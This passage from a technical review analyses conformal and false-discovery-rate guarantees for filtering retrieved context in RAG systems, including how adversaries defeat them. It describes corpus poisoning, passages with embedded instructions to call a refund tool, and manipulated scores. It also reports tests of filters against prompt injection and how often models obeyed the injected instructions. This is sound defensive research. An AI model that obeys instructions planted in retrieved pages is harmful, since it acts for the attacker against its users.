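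*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a system called Conformal-RAG. The system filters the claims in an answer the model has already written, so it doesn't control the context the model receives. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims. For each claim, the system multiplies each retrieved document's similarity to the query by its similarity to the claim, and takes the highest product as the claim's score.

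For calibration, GPT-4o is given the correct answer and labels each claim as factual or not. Each calibration question contributes one number, the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are factual. The rank rule turns these numbers into a cutoff for each group. With an 85% target, GPT-4o should judge at least 85% of the filtered answers in each group to contain only factual claims, on average over calibration sets.

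In a test with a single cutoff and an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims on FActScore, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, while a conformal filter that relied on the language model's own confidence removed 86.8%. The difference comes from the retrieved documents and the better score, not from the use of groups. In the grouped test on medical questions, both methods came close to their targets in each of five groups, though the confidence-based filter fell slightly short in one group at looser targets.

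The experiment supplied each question's group, but a deployed system would have to infer it, and Manoharan's work on retrieval across subject areas showed how much wrong assignments can weaken a bound. Grouping also leaves fewer labels for each group. At a 90% target, splitting 1,000 calibration queries into ten groups of 100 raises the standard deviation of true coverage from about one percentage point to about three in each group. Groups can be defined by a feature visible beforehand, such as the query's highest score, but not by difficulty, which is unknown until someone has labelled the passages.

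*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) filters synthetic training data without using fixed groups. Its cutoff varies smoothly with the input, and its guarantee applies to a neighbourhood of similar inputs. Coverage in that neighbourhood can differ from the target, but the method can estimate by how much.

### Labels from a language model

Chakraborty and colleagues used Llama to label both their calibration and their test snippets, so the coverage they measured could look equally good even if Llama systematically disagreed with people. They make the guarantee conditional on consistent labelling across topics.

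Language models tend to label too many documents relevant. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared three models with four experts on 812 query-document pairs from Brazilian law. All three models gave higher relevance grades than the experts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.32 and 0.53. The team advises against using model labels to measure precision or recall, which are closely tied to the quantities these guarantees bound.

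Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. On 19% to 45% of passages, the model answered "relevant" where people had answered "irrelevant", and the reverse happened on only 2% to 11%. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so filtering out low-confidence labels wouldn't help much. Stronger models agree more closely with people. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching captions to images, OpenAI's o3 had a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with individual annotators, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators.

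A wrong label can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on the direction of the error. In the earlier conformal filter, 19 relevant calibration snippets put the cutoff at 0.58. If a generous labeller also marks ten irrelevant snippets as relevant, the rank rule picks the third-lowest of 29 relevance scores, which lowers the cutoff to, say, 0.51. If a strict labeller instead misses the four relevant snippets with the lowest scores, 15 remain and the cutoff rises to, say, 0.65.

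For the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, suppose the generous labeller calls the ten highest-scoring of the 99 irrelevant calibration passages relevant, which removes them from the irrelevant set. Suppose the strict labeller instead calls five relevant passages that score above 0.91 irrelevant, which adds them to that set. The table shows what each rule would then do with the ten-passage example.

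| Labeller | Conformal filter, 90% target | BH, level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | admits 6, of which 2 irrelevant | admits 4, of which 1 irrelevant |
| Generous | admits 8, of which 4 irrelevant | admits 6, of which 2 irrelevant |
| Strict | admits 4, of which 1 irrelevant | admits nothing |

Both rules admit more snippets when labels are generous and fewer when labels are strict. If a strict labeller always overlooks the four lowest-scoring of 19 relevant snippets, the filter's true coverage is 15/20, or 75%. The same labeller would overlook similar snippets in a test set, so testing might never reveal the shortfall. Language models mostly err on the generous side, so a coverage guarantee calibrated on their labels will probably hold, though contexts will be longer. A bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) calibrated on the same labels is more likely to fail.

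### Correcting for wrong labels

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, studied how label errors affect the FDR. They simulated candidates with a numerical quality, added errors to the calibration values and ran Jin and Candès's conformal selection method. When the errors averaged zero, the FDR stayed below its target, but power, the share of good candidates selected, fell by more than 20%. When the errors made calibration items look better than they were, as a generous labeller would, the FDR rose above its target.

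Their correction reweights the calibration items labelled irrelevant. An item with features $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{irrelevant} \mid x)}{P(\text{labelled irrelevant} \mid x)}.$$

If a labeller calls one irrelevant item in five relevant, whatever its content, and never makes the opposite mistake, every weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25. For $n$ calibration items and $m$ candidates, the method estimates the false discovery proportion at cutoff $t$ as

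$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{total weight of items labelled irrelevant that score at least } t}{\text{number of candidates that score at least } t}$$

and uses the loosest cutoff at which this estimate is no higher than the target.

In simulations with 2,000 calibration items and 2,000 candidates, the corrected method found more good candidates than the uncorrected one, even when the team estimated the labeller's error rates from 500 items with both true and noisy labels. It also found more on images labelled by crowd workers, where both methods met a 5% target.

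The FDR guarantee holds only asymptotically, as both the calibration set and the candidate pool grow, so it doesn't cover a pool of ten passages. The simplest way to estimate the weights assumes that the labeller's error rate depends only on the true label. A language model that mistakes near-misses for evidence violates this assumption, because it errs most on the irrelevant passages that score highest.

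A team that only wants to check a fixed filter has an easier problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate how often a judge catches real failures (TPR) and how often it flags successes by mistake (FPR), using a small set of human labels. A true failure rate of $\alpha$ then appears in the judge's labels as

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true failure rate of 25% appears as 30%. The test subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the TPR, the FPR and the judge's measured rate. With 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the margin at 95% confidence is about 5 points. The judge's measured rate must then be below 25%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 19%. A test on the 100 human labels alone would require a measured rate of about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels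 gain very little because the small number of human labels limits the test's precision.

All these corrections treat labelling errors as accidents, whereas someone who poisons a calibration set can place errors where they move the cutoff most.

### When queries or documents change

Users start asking about a new product, a policy replaces an older one, or a tool returns its output in a new format. Old calibration examples then resemble new queries less and less. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, respond by giving each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, usually lower for older examples. The threshold becomes the smallest $\tau$ for which

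$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}{1 + \sum_i w_i} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ is the nonconformity score of example $i$. The 1 in the denominator again stands for the new example, and equal weights of 1 give back the ordinary rank rule.

The rank argument relies on being able to swap the new example with any calibration example. If a swap changes the distribution of the scores only slightly, the argument fails only slightly. For independent examples, this gives

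$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha - \frac{2\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of $s_i$ and the new score. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples and $d_i$ grows by 0.0001 with each step back in time. With equal weights, coverage could fall up to 10 percentage points below its target. If the weights instead start at 0.99 for the newest example and shrink by 1% with each step back, coverage could fall up to 2 points below the target. The effective sample size, by the formula given earlier, drops from 1,000 to about 199, so the cutoff varies more between calibration sets. The weights also add up to slightly less than 99, so a 99% target would force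 the filter to admit everything.

Weights fixed in advance preserve the marginal guarantee if nothing has changed. However, a team can't compute the bound from its data, because the distances $d_i$ are unknown. In tests on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound that is usually tighter, based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighted approach to average losses. ToolChain-CRC corrects for drift by weighting runs according to similarity instead of age.

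If only the mix of queries has changed, a team can instead weight each example by how much more or less common its type has become. Barber and colleagues note that this approach needs accurate weights and assumes that the link between a query and its relevant passages has not changed.

Adding any number of irrelevant documents to the corpus leaves the coverage guarantee intact as long as the search still returns the relevant passages, because coverage depends only on their scores. The BH guarantee can fail, however, if the new documents closely resemble real evidence. They then score higher than the irrelevant calibration passages, and BH admits too many of them.

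### Noticing the change

A monitor can track scores without labels. A conformal test martingale ranks each new score among the earlier ones and bets against the assumption that all ranks are equally likely. If the scores are exchangeable, the chance that these bets ever grow the starting stake 20-fold is at most 5%. One weakness is that post-change scores join the comparison pool and soon look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses monitors that instead compare new scores with a fixed reference set and apply a penalty for the set's limited size.

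A team can't detect every failure from scores alone. When a new refund policy replaces an old one, the outdated passage may score exactly as before even though it no longer answers the question. Scores can also change harmlessly, so the team needs fresh labels to find out whether coverage has fallen.

The number depends on how large a drop matters. For a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing the drop, the usual approximation gives these figures:

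| Coverage falls from 90% to | Independent relevant passages needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 100 |
| 85% | about 360 |

The labelling work is much larger than it appears from these numbers, because labellers have to search the discarded passages for relevant ones the filter missed. If one candidate in ten is relevant, they have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen candidates to find 100 relevant ones. Checking for irrelevant material takes less work, since they need to read only what the filter admitted.

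Repeating the test every month would give a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year, if the tests are independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) makes the same point about fixed-sample tests in general. Betting avoids the problem here too. A monitor could double its stake whenever the filter misses a relevant passage and multiply it by 8/9 whenever the filter keeps one. At 90% coverage the bet is fair, and at 80% the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 70 labelled passages.

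This monitor is slow to detect a drop in coverage that comes late. The stake usually shrinks while coverage stays at 90%, so if coverage falls to 80% after 300 labelled passages, the monitor needs about 315 more to raise an alarm. Restarting the monitor at intervals limits the delay, but the restarts have to share the 5% false-alarm probability.

Recalibrating after a known change doesn't always require new labels. If a team replaces its embedding model, the old relevance labels are still valid, so it can score the same passages again and compute a new cutoff. If it adds documents, it can rerun the calibration queries and label only the new passages that the search returns. If users start asking different things, the team needs new queries, with labels for each.

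## What can an adversary who writes some of the candidates do to these guarantees?

An adversary looks for the change that does the most damage, which accidents such as wrong labels and drifting queries rarely do. Anyone who can edit a wiki page, post a review or publish a tool can write text that a search may later return. Some of the guarantees still hold in full when this happens, but a single hostile item can break others.

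### What the adversary controls

A hostile item in the candidate pool affects only the queries that return it, but one in the calibration set can move the cutoff for every query. A team can unknowingly let hostile documents into the calibration set if it reruns its calibration queries after someone has added them to the corpus. We assume for now that the calibration set is clean and the adversary can write only to the pool.

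The contamination budget is the assumed maximum number of hostile items. One forged web page may supply a passage or two per query. The number of hostile tools is harder to limit, because the owner of a connected server can register hundreds.

Adversaries also differ in what they know. Some can only guess the topic of a query, while others know the scoring model, the cutoff and even the other candidates' scores. If the embedding model is public, an adversary can try out wordings in private until one scores high enough.

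*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies attackers who alter network traffic to mislead a detector. If the score depends only on features the attacker can't change, the altered input gets exactly the same score as the original, so coverage is the same as without the attack, even if the attacker knows the calibration set, the cutoff and the true label. If the attacker can change the score, they can use this knowledge to pick the most damaging alteration available to them. For a passage, the publisher's verified identity could be a fixed feature, but similarity to the query can't be, because the adversary writes the text.

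### A limit on every score-based filter

Let $G$ be the distribution of scores for genuine relevant items, $H$ the distribution for hostile ones and $\delta$ the total variation distance between them, so that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$. Suppose a filter admits an item whenever its score is in some set $A$, such as all scores above 0.58. If it keeps genuine items with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then

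$$H(A) \ge G(A) - \delta \ge 1 - \alpha - \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0.3$, a filter that keeps 90% of genuine items therefore admits at least 60% of hostile ones, no matter which scores it accepts. A better scoring model can help by increasing $\delta$, but only if hostile text differs from genuine text in a way the model can detect.

*Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction, based on the overlap $\rho = 1 - \delta$ of the two distributions. If a share $w$ of all items is hostile and the filter keeps a share $\kappa$ of the genuine ones, the hostile share of what it keeps is at most

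$$\frac{w\rho}{(1-w)\kappa + w\rho}.$$

This holds if the genuine distribution is at least as dense as the hostile one at every score the filter accepts. With $w = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the upper bound is 8.0%, and the indistinguishability limit gives a lower bound of 6.9%.

These figures describe one fixed kind of attack, but the adversary can influence $\delta$. If they copy a genuine passage and change one number, the copy's similarity to the query barely changes, so $\delta$ is close to 0 and the filter admits about 90% of such copies. Even at a large $\delta$ such as 0.7, where the filter may admit only 20% of hostile items, ten attempts get at least one through 89% of the time if the outcomes are independent.

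An ordinary cutoff can do much worse than the limit requires. If hostile items always score 0.99 and genuine ones never do, $\delta$ is 1 and a filter could in principle exclude every hostile item, but a rule that admits everything above 0.58 admits them all. Rejecting implausibly high scores would stop this attack, but the adversary could respond by imitating genuine scores, which would lower $\delta$.

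A hostile passage may also be relevant. Suppose a page answers a customer's question correctly but also contains an instruction to call the refund tool. A labeller who judges only relevance would mark it relevant, so admitting it counts as a success for coverage and adds nothing to the false discovery proportion. Even with a perfect relevance score, the system would admit this page, and every relevance guarantee would still hold.

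A team could change the null hypothesis from "this candidate is irrelevant" to "this candidate is irrelevant or hostile". The conformal p-values would then require hostile calibration examples that are exchangeable with future attacks. Exchangeability is hard to justify when the adversary can study the filter before writing.

### Which error grows

Suppose an adversary adds two hostile passages to the ten-passage example, neither of which helps answer the query. Both score 0.95, higher than all 99 irrelevant calibration passages, so each has a p-value of 0.01. The table shows recall and the share of admitted passages that are irrelevant or hostile, for the clean and attacked pools.

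| Rule | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Unsuitable share, clean | Unsuitable share, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Conformal cutoff at 0.58 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/6 | 4/8 |
| Largest gap | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (BH), level 0.2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/6 |
| BH, level 0.1 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Top-5 is the only rule here that loses evidence, because each hostile passage in the top five displaces another passage. Five hostile passages at the top would leave no room for anything else. Calibrating $k$ doesn't prevent this, because the guarantee concerns the ranks of relevant passages, and hostile passages push those ranks down.

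The coverage guarantee of a fixed cutoff survives any number of hostile items, just as it survives harmless additions to the corpus, but only under some conditions that real systems often break:

- The genuine items have to reach the filter. If the search returns only 40 candidates, 40 hostile passages that outrank everything else can keep all the evidence out of the pool.
- The prompt must have room for everything the filter admits. A length cap that keeps the highest-scoring passages turns the cutoff back into a top-k rule.
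- An item's score can't depend on the other candidates. Intrator and colleagues divided each score by the highest one for its query, which would raise the passage at rank 6 from 0.60 to 0.66. With a hostile passage at 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.63, so a cutoff of 0.65 would now drop it.
- The adversary can't edit the genuine items. Someone who can reword a relevant passage can lower its score.

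The largest-gap rule did well in the table only because the adversary placed both passages badly. If one hostile passage scores 1.00 and the other 0.705, the second splits the old gap of 0.17 into two gaps of 0.085, so the largest gap is now the 0.09 between 1.00 and 0.91. The rule then admits only the hostile passage at 1.00, and recall falls to zero. The version with five extra passages would still recover three of the four relevant ones.

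Adding hostile candidates with very small p-values never makes BH drop a passage it would otherwise admit. If BH admitted $k$ of $m$ candidates before, and $h$ such hostile candidates are added, the limit for the old $k$-th candidate rises from $qk/m$ to $q(k+h)/(m+h)$. This makes it easier for all the other candidates to be admitted, including the ordinary irrelevant ones.

Low-scoring junk has the opposite effect, because it increases $m$ without increasing the number of small p-values. Adding ten passages with p-values near 1 to the clean example reduces the number of passages BH admits at level 0.2 from four to three. Adding eleven makes BH admit nothing, so all the evidence is lost even though the false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee still holds. This attack is difficult if a search returns only a fixed number of top results, since junk wouldn't be among them, but easy if one server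 can add dozens of tools to a registry and BH runs over the whole list.

### How BH's bound changes

In an attacked pool, let $V$ be the number of ordinary irrelevant items that BH admits, $B$ the number of hostile ones and $R$ the number of all admitted items. The expected unsuitable share has two parts:

$$E\!\left[\frac{V+B}{\max(1,R)}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(1,R)}\right] + E\!\left[\frac{B}{\max(1,R)}\right].$$

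By the earlier proof for BH, each ordinary irrelevant candidate contributes at most $q/m$ to the first part. This remains true if some of the other candidates are hostile, provided that the p-values of the ordinary irrelevant candidates are independent of each other and of the hostile ones. With $m_0$ ordinary irrelevant candidates among $m$ in total,

$$E\!\left[\frac{V+B}{\max(1,R)}\right] \le \frac{q\,m_0}{m} + E\!\left[\frac{B}{\max(1,R)}\right] \le q + E\!\left[\frac{B}{\max(1,R)}\right].$$

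Conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence under which BH remains valid. The bound therefore also holds for them if the ordinary irrelevant passages are independent of each other and the adversary writes without seeing any of the genuine or calibration scores.

In the attacked example at level 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × 6/12 = 0.1. If hostile items made up two of every six admitted items on average, the second term would be 0.33 and the bound 0.43. Setting $q$ lets an engineer control only the first term. Lowering $q$ can increase the second, because BH then admits fewer genuine items while the hostile ones still pass.

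### When one changed score is enough

Chen and colleagues studied an adversary who sees all the p-values, knows which null hypotheses are true and may change up to $c$ of them before BH runs. Their attack takes $c$ true nulls with large p-values and moves them low enough for BH to reject. It places them so that BH's rejection region expands as far as possible and takes in other items too. For independent p-values, they prove that the FDR rises by exactly

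$$E\!\left[\frac{c}{\text{number of rejections after the attack}}\right],$$

leaving aside cases with fewer than $c$ large null p-values to move. This is the hostile share from the bound above.

In the ten-passage example, BH at level 0.09 admits nothing from the clean pool. Suppose an adversary rewrites the irrelevant passage at rank 10 so that its p-value falls from 0.58 to 0.01. BH then admits four passages, two of them unsuitable. The rewritten passage expands the region by raising the limits for the others, which lets in two relevant passages and the irrelevant one at rank 3.

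Chen and colleagues applied BH at level 0.10 to 1,000 simulated hypotheses, 900 of them true nulls. The test scores of the other 100 averaged 0, 1 or 2 standard deviations above those of the nulls, depending on the simulation. Without an attack, the FDR would be 0.09.

| p-values changed | FDR, no separation | FDR, 1 standard deviation | FDR, 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
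| 5 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

With no separation, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) rejects nothing 90% of the time. In those cases, changing one p-value makes it reject a true null and usually nothing else, so the false discovery proportion goes from 0 to 1. With a separation of two standard deviations, one change adds only 0.05 to that proportion, consistent with a typical total of about 20 rejections. A false rejection is a smaller share of the total when BH makes more genuine discoveries, so the attack works best when BH finds little. Stricter levels make BH more vulnerable because they leave fewer rejections.

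When most hypotheses are true nulls, an adversary who doesn't know which ones they are can pick large p-values at random and do nearly as well as one who does, since most large p-values belong to true nulls. With full knowledge, small changes can be enough. Chen and colleagues found the best possible attack for a single change. At two standard deviations, it raised the FDR about as much as the simpler attack (0.140 against 0.139), but moved the test score by only 0.14 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.56.

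They also ran the attack on real credit-card data, using conformal p-values from 141,657 genuine transactions to look for 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions. At level 0.10, changing five p-values raised the FDR from 0.08 to 0.17, and changing 20 raised it from 0.09 to 0.31. With 20 changes, the average number of flagged transactions grew from 58 to 89, so the attack also brought in about eleven transactions whose p-values it had not changed. The attack chooses p-values directly, whereas a real adversary has to find an input that produces them. This is probably not very hard for passages, since repeating the words of an expected query raises a passage's similarity to it.

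Context selection is close to the worst case in these results. A genetic study may make hundreds of discoveries that dilute one false result, but many queries have only one to four relevant passages. If a query has one relevant passage and BH admits it together with one hostile passage, at least half of the admitted passages are unsuitable.

### Sources that report false scores

In some systems, each source scores its own items and sends the results to a central server. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control*, studied this arrangement under Byzantine attacks, in which an adversary captures some of the sources and can change their p-values to anything before the server runs BH.

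In the strongest version, the adversary knows which captured hypotheses are true nulls. They change the p-values of those to 0 and the rest of the captured p-values to 1, which adds false discoveries and hides true ones. With $n$ hypotheses in total, $n_0$ true nulls and $a$ captured true nulls, the FDR becomes

$$a\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\max(1,R)}\right] + \frac{q(n_0 - a)}{n}.$$

If $R$ is the number of rejections under that attack, no other way of rewriting the captured p-values can exceed this expression. The result requires that the true-null p-values are independent of each other and of the other p-values, and that the adversary sees only the captured sources.

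The experiments used 10,000 hypotheses and a level of 0.05. In one setting, 8,000 of the hypotheses were true nulls and the attacker captured a fifth of the p-values. If the captured fifth is a typical sample, the attacker's 1,600 zeros make up most of the roughly 1,800 rejections, and the formula gives an FDR of about 0.92.

A more realistic adversary has to guess which hypotheses are true nulls. It runs BH on the captured p-values and treats every hypothesis BH doesn't reject as null. The damage was almost the same as when the adversary knew the true nulls.

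Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences. If the server knows which sources the adversary has captured and that this is the attack, it can restore FDR control by replacing every reported 0 with a random number between 0 and 1. The other defence is to delete the zeros. But a slightly more careful adversary can defeat both by rescaling the p-values of suspected nulls into the range of suspected discoveries, and vice versa. No p-value is then conspicuously 0, and the server can't tell false reports from true ones. This attack raised the FDR steeply even when the adversary held only a few sources.

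The attack weakened when nearly all the hypotheses were true nulls. The adversary's own BH test then rejected very few hypotheses, so the adversary mistook most of the captured discoveries for nulls and gave them small p-values, which helped the server find them. Randomly shuffling the captured p-values among their hypotheses did less harm, and the FDR rose in proportion to the share of captured sources.

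Most retrieval systems score every candidate themselves, so an adversary who writes a passage has less control than one who reports its p-value. The study is more relevant to searches that combine ranked results from outside providers. An adversary may also be able to exploit a score that the system learns from data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (2025) derives an upper bound on the damage an adversary can do to AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to produce its scores and controls the FDR when there is no adversary.

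### An adversary who sees the other scores

The bound of $q$ plus the hostile share assumes that hostile p-values are independent of the ordinary irrelevant ones. An adversary who can see the whole pool may break that assumption. Suppose there are 100 candidates, $q$ is 0.1 and the smallest p-value among the ordinary irrelevant ones is 0.004. BH admits that candidate only if it admits at least four in total, which raises the limit to 0.1 × 4/100 = 0.004. The adversary can therefore supply exactly three items with tiny p-values. If BH admits nothing else, the ordinary irrelevant candidate makes up a quarter of the admitted items. Supplying two such items would have left it out, and supplying 20 would have made it a much smaller share.

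Dwork, Su and Zhang (2015) bounded the damage from this kind of tailoring in *Private False Discovery Rate Control*. They were adding random noise to p-values to protect people's data, which broke the usual proof for BH, so they needed a proof with weaker assumptions. Their theorem requires the p-values of the true nulls to be independent of each other, but lets an adversary set all the other p-values after seeing the null ones. The FDR is then at most $q\log(1/q) + Cq$, however many candidates there are.

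They state that $C$ is below 3, but their outline doesn't establish this. The proof adds two terms, and the constants they give for these terms, one of them from *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (Dwork, Su and Zhang, 2018), sum to about 4.6. The later paper bounds a relaxed version of the FDR that ignores pools with only one false discovery, not the ordinary FDR, and the worst case for this version is about $2.41q$. If the measure ignores pools with fewer than ten false discoveries, the worst case falls to about $1.32q$. The logarithm therefore comes from pools where a single irrelevant item gets in, which are common when a system admits only a few passages.

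Su (2018), in *The FDR-Linking Theorem*, settled the constant by proving that $C = 1$ is enough. Let $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m_0)}$ be the p-values of the ordinary irrelevant candidates. If BH admits $V$ of them and $R$ candidates in total, the largest of those $V$ p-values is at most $qR/m$. Rearranging this gives

$$\frac{V}{R} \le \frac{qV}{m\,p_{(V)}} \le \frac{a}{S}, \qquad a = \frac{q\,m_0}{m}, \qquad S = \min_j \frac{m_0\,p_{(j)}}{j}.$$

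The right-hand side doesn't involve the adversary's p-values. When the irrelevant p-values are independent and uniform, $S$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Since $V/R$ can't exceed 1,

$$E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(1,R)}\right] \le a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{s}\,ds = a + a\log\frac{1}{a} \le q + q\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

Su also shows that the true nulls don't have to be independent if they have the positive dependence that BH allows. Conformal p-values have this dependence if the irrelevant passages are independent of each other. For small $q$ and many candidates, a fully informed adversary can come arbitrarily close to the bound, so no better constant is possible in general.

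| Level $q$ | Adversary can't see other scores | Fully informed, $C = 3$ | Fully informed, $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

BH has to run at a level $q$ of about 2% to keep this part of the error below 10% against a fully informed adversary. If the adversary sees every irrelevant p-value except the smallest, and these p-values are independent, Su proves a bound of $3.5q$. This is lower than the bound for a fully informed adversary, $q + q\log(1/q)$, only when $q$ is below about 0.08.

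In this theorem, the items that the adversary controls count as correct discoveries. It therefore bounds only the ordinary irrelevant items that come in with them. If the adversary's items are hostile, their own share comes on top:

$$E\!\left[\frac{V+B}{\max(1,R)}\right] \le q + q\log\frac{1}{q} + E\!\left[\frac{B}{\max(1,R)}\right].$$

In the example with 100 candidates, all four admitted items would then be unsuitable, three of them hostile. An adversary who wants the model to read hostile text has little reason to adjust the amount so carefully. The logarithm matters more if the planted items are relevant and harmless, and are there only to get irrelevant material admitted with them.

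Dependence between scores can also raise the FDR without an adversary. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs correlated, normally distributed scores for which BH's FDR exceeds its target level. In the one-sided case, which resembles relevance scoring, the irrelevant scores rise and fall together and move in the opposite direction to the relevant ones. For some such scores, the FDR is about 0.15 at level 0.10 and 0.28 at level 0.20. Ranking scores that must sum to 1 are also negatively dependent, but probably more mildly.

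The e-BH and Benjamini–Yekutieli procedures avoid the logarithmic term even if the adversary sees every score, because they are valid under any dependence. Their expected unsuitable share is at most $q$ plus the hostile share if the calibration set is clean and the adversary can't alter the ordinary irrelevant items. Neither procedure limits the hostile share. With a cutoff of 0.79, the two hostile passages scoring 0.95 have the same e-value as the four best genuine candidates, and e-BH at level 0.2 admits all six.

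## How well do filters keep hostile items out in tests?

Many systems screen for hostile text with a separate filter, such as a trained classifier, a language model acting as a judge or a simple rule. A test of such a filter has to report both the share of hostile items it admits and the share of honest items it drops, because it is easy to lower either one by raising the other. For example, *MemPoison* (2026), which tests defences for agents' stored memories, includes a control that rejects every new memory, so it blocks 100% of attacks but keeps 0% of honest memories. Yet when Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published filter evaluations in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, 12 did not report the share of honest items dropped at the cutoff in use.

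### Passages from a search

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested a filter that drops documents containing too many of the query's words. They used 623 queries from two collections and added five hostile documents per query, about 0.1% of each collection. Against the attack that was harder to filter, a strict cutoff left a hostile document in the top ten for 5.3% of queries on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus. But honest evidence also repeats the query's words, and on the clean collections the strict cutoff reduced nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, from 0.465 to 0.082 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 on NFCorpus. A loose cutoff kept SciFact's score at 0.440 but let hostile documents into the top ten for 78% of queries. Reranking for variety, another common suggestion, did not reduce exposure.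 The attacker did not adapt to the filter.

The trained filter in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) did much better. It scores each page by combining its relevance with signs of search manipulation and embedded instructions. Across 300 test queries with four kinds of hostile page each, the filter cut the share of hostile pages reaching the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8% with keyword search, and clean ranking quality barely changed. The attacker was again fixed in advance, and the training data included all four kinds of page. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter removed the hostile page from 83 contexts. However, the team confirmed no case where a model obeyed the page even without the filter, so the follow-up doesn't show how much harm the filter prevents.

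Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff to drop at most 0.5% of honest candidates in the calibration data. On test data it dropped 0.59% to 0.65%, and they state that their rule does not guarantee a bound. A conformal cutoff could guarantee an average drop rate of at most 0.5% for exchangeable honest candidates. With one candidate per query, this would take at least 199 calibration queries, and the team had 154.

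*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) tests small models that score a text on fixed questions, such as whether it instructs an AI, but generate no text. The best model, Kev-4B, takes 76 milliseconds per passage. The table covers 986 queries for which the search returned a page with an injected instruction. "Cleaning" means removing hidden elements, normalising characters and asking the model for citations. The last column shows the share of benign pages containing instructions for human readers that were dropped.

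| Defence | Attacks the model obeyed | Benign pages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt only | 27.9% | none |
| Cleaning | 13.6% | not measured |
| Cleaning and Kev, cutoff 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Cleaning and Kev, cutoff 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Cleaning and a 70-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.3% |

The 2.2% is 4 of 186 pages, all built from eight templates, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of benign page. The first column also depends on the model that reads the passages, here the older Llama-3.1-8B. With only the warning, 57.4% of the attacks succeeded against the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

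In a second test, each of 200 queries had 30 candidate pages, two thirds of them fake. Without a filter, 92% of the top ten were fake, and answer accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. Filtering the top ten removed nearly all the fakes but left an average of 0.8 pages per query, and accuracy was only 23%. Filtering all 30 candidates before choosing the top ten brought accuracy back to 83%. The filter was the same in both cases, but filtering only the top ten did not help because few honest pages were among them.

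### Groups of passages that agree

Several hostile passages may support the same false answer, which defeats defences that trust agreement between sources. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) presents CoordGuard, which treats close agreement as a warning sign. CoordGuard measures how similar the retrieved passages are to each other and to the query, links those that are unusually similar, and removes the highest-scoring linked group.

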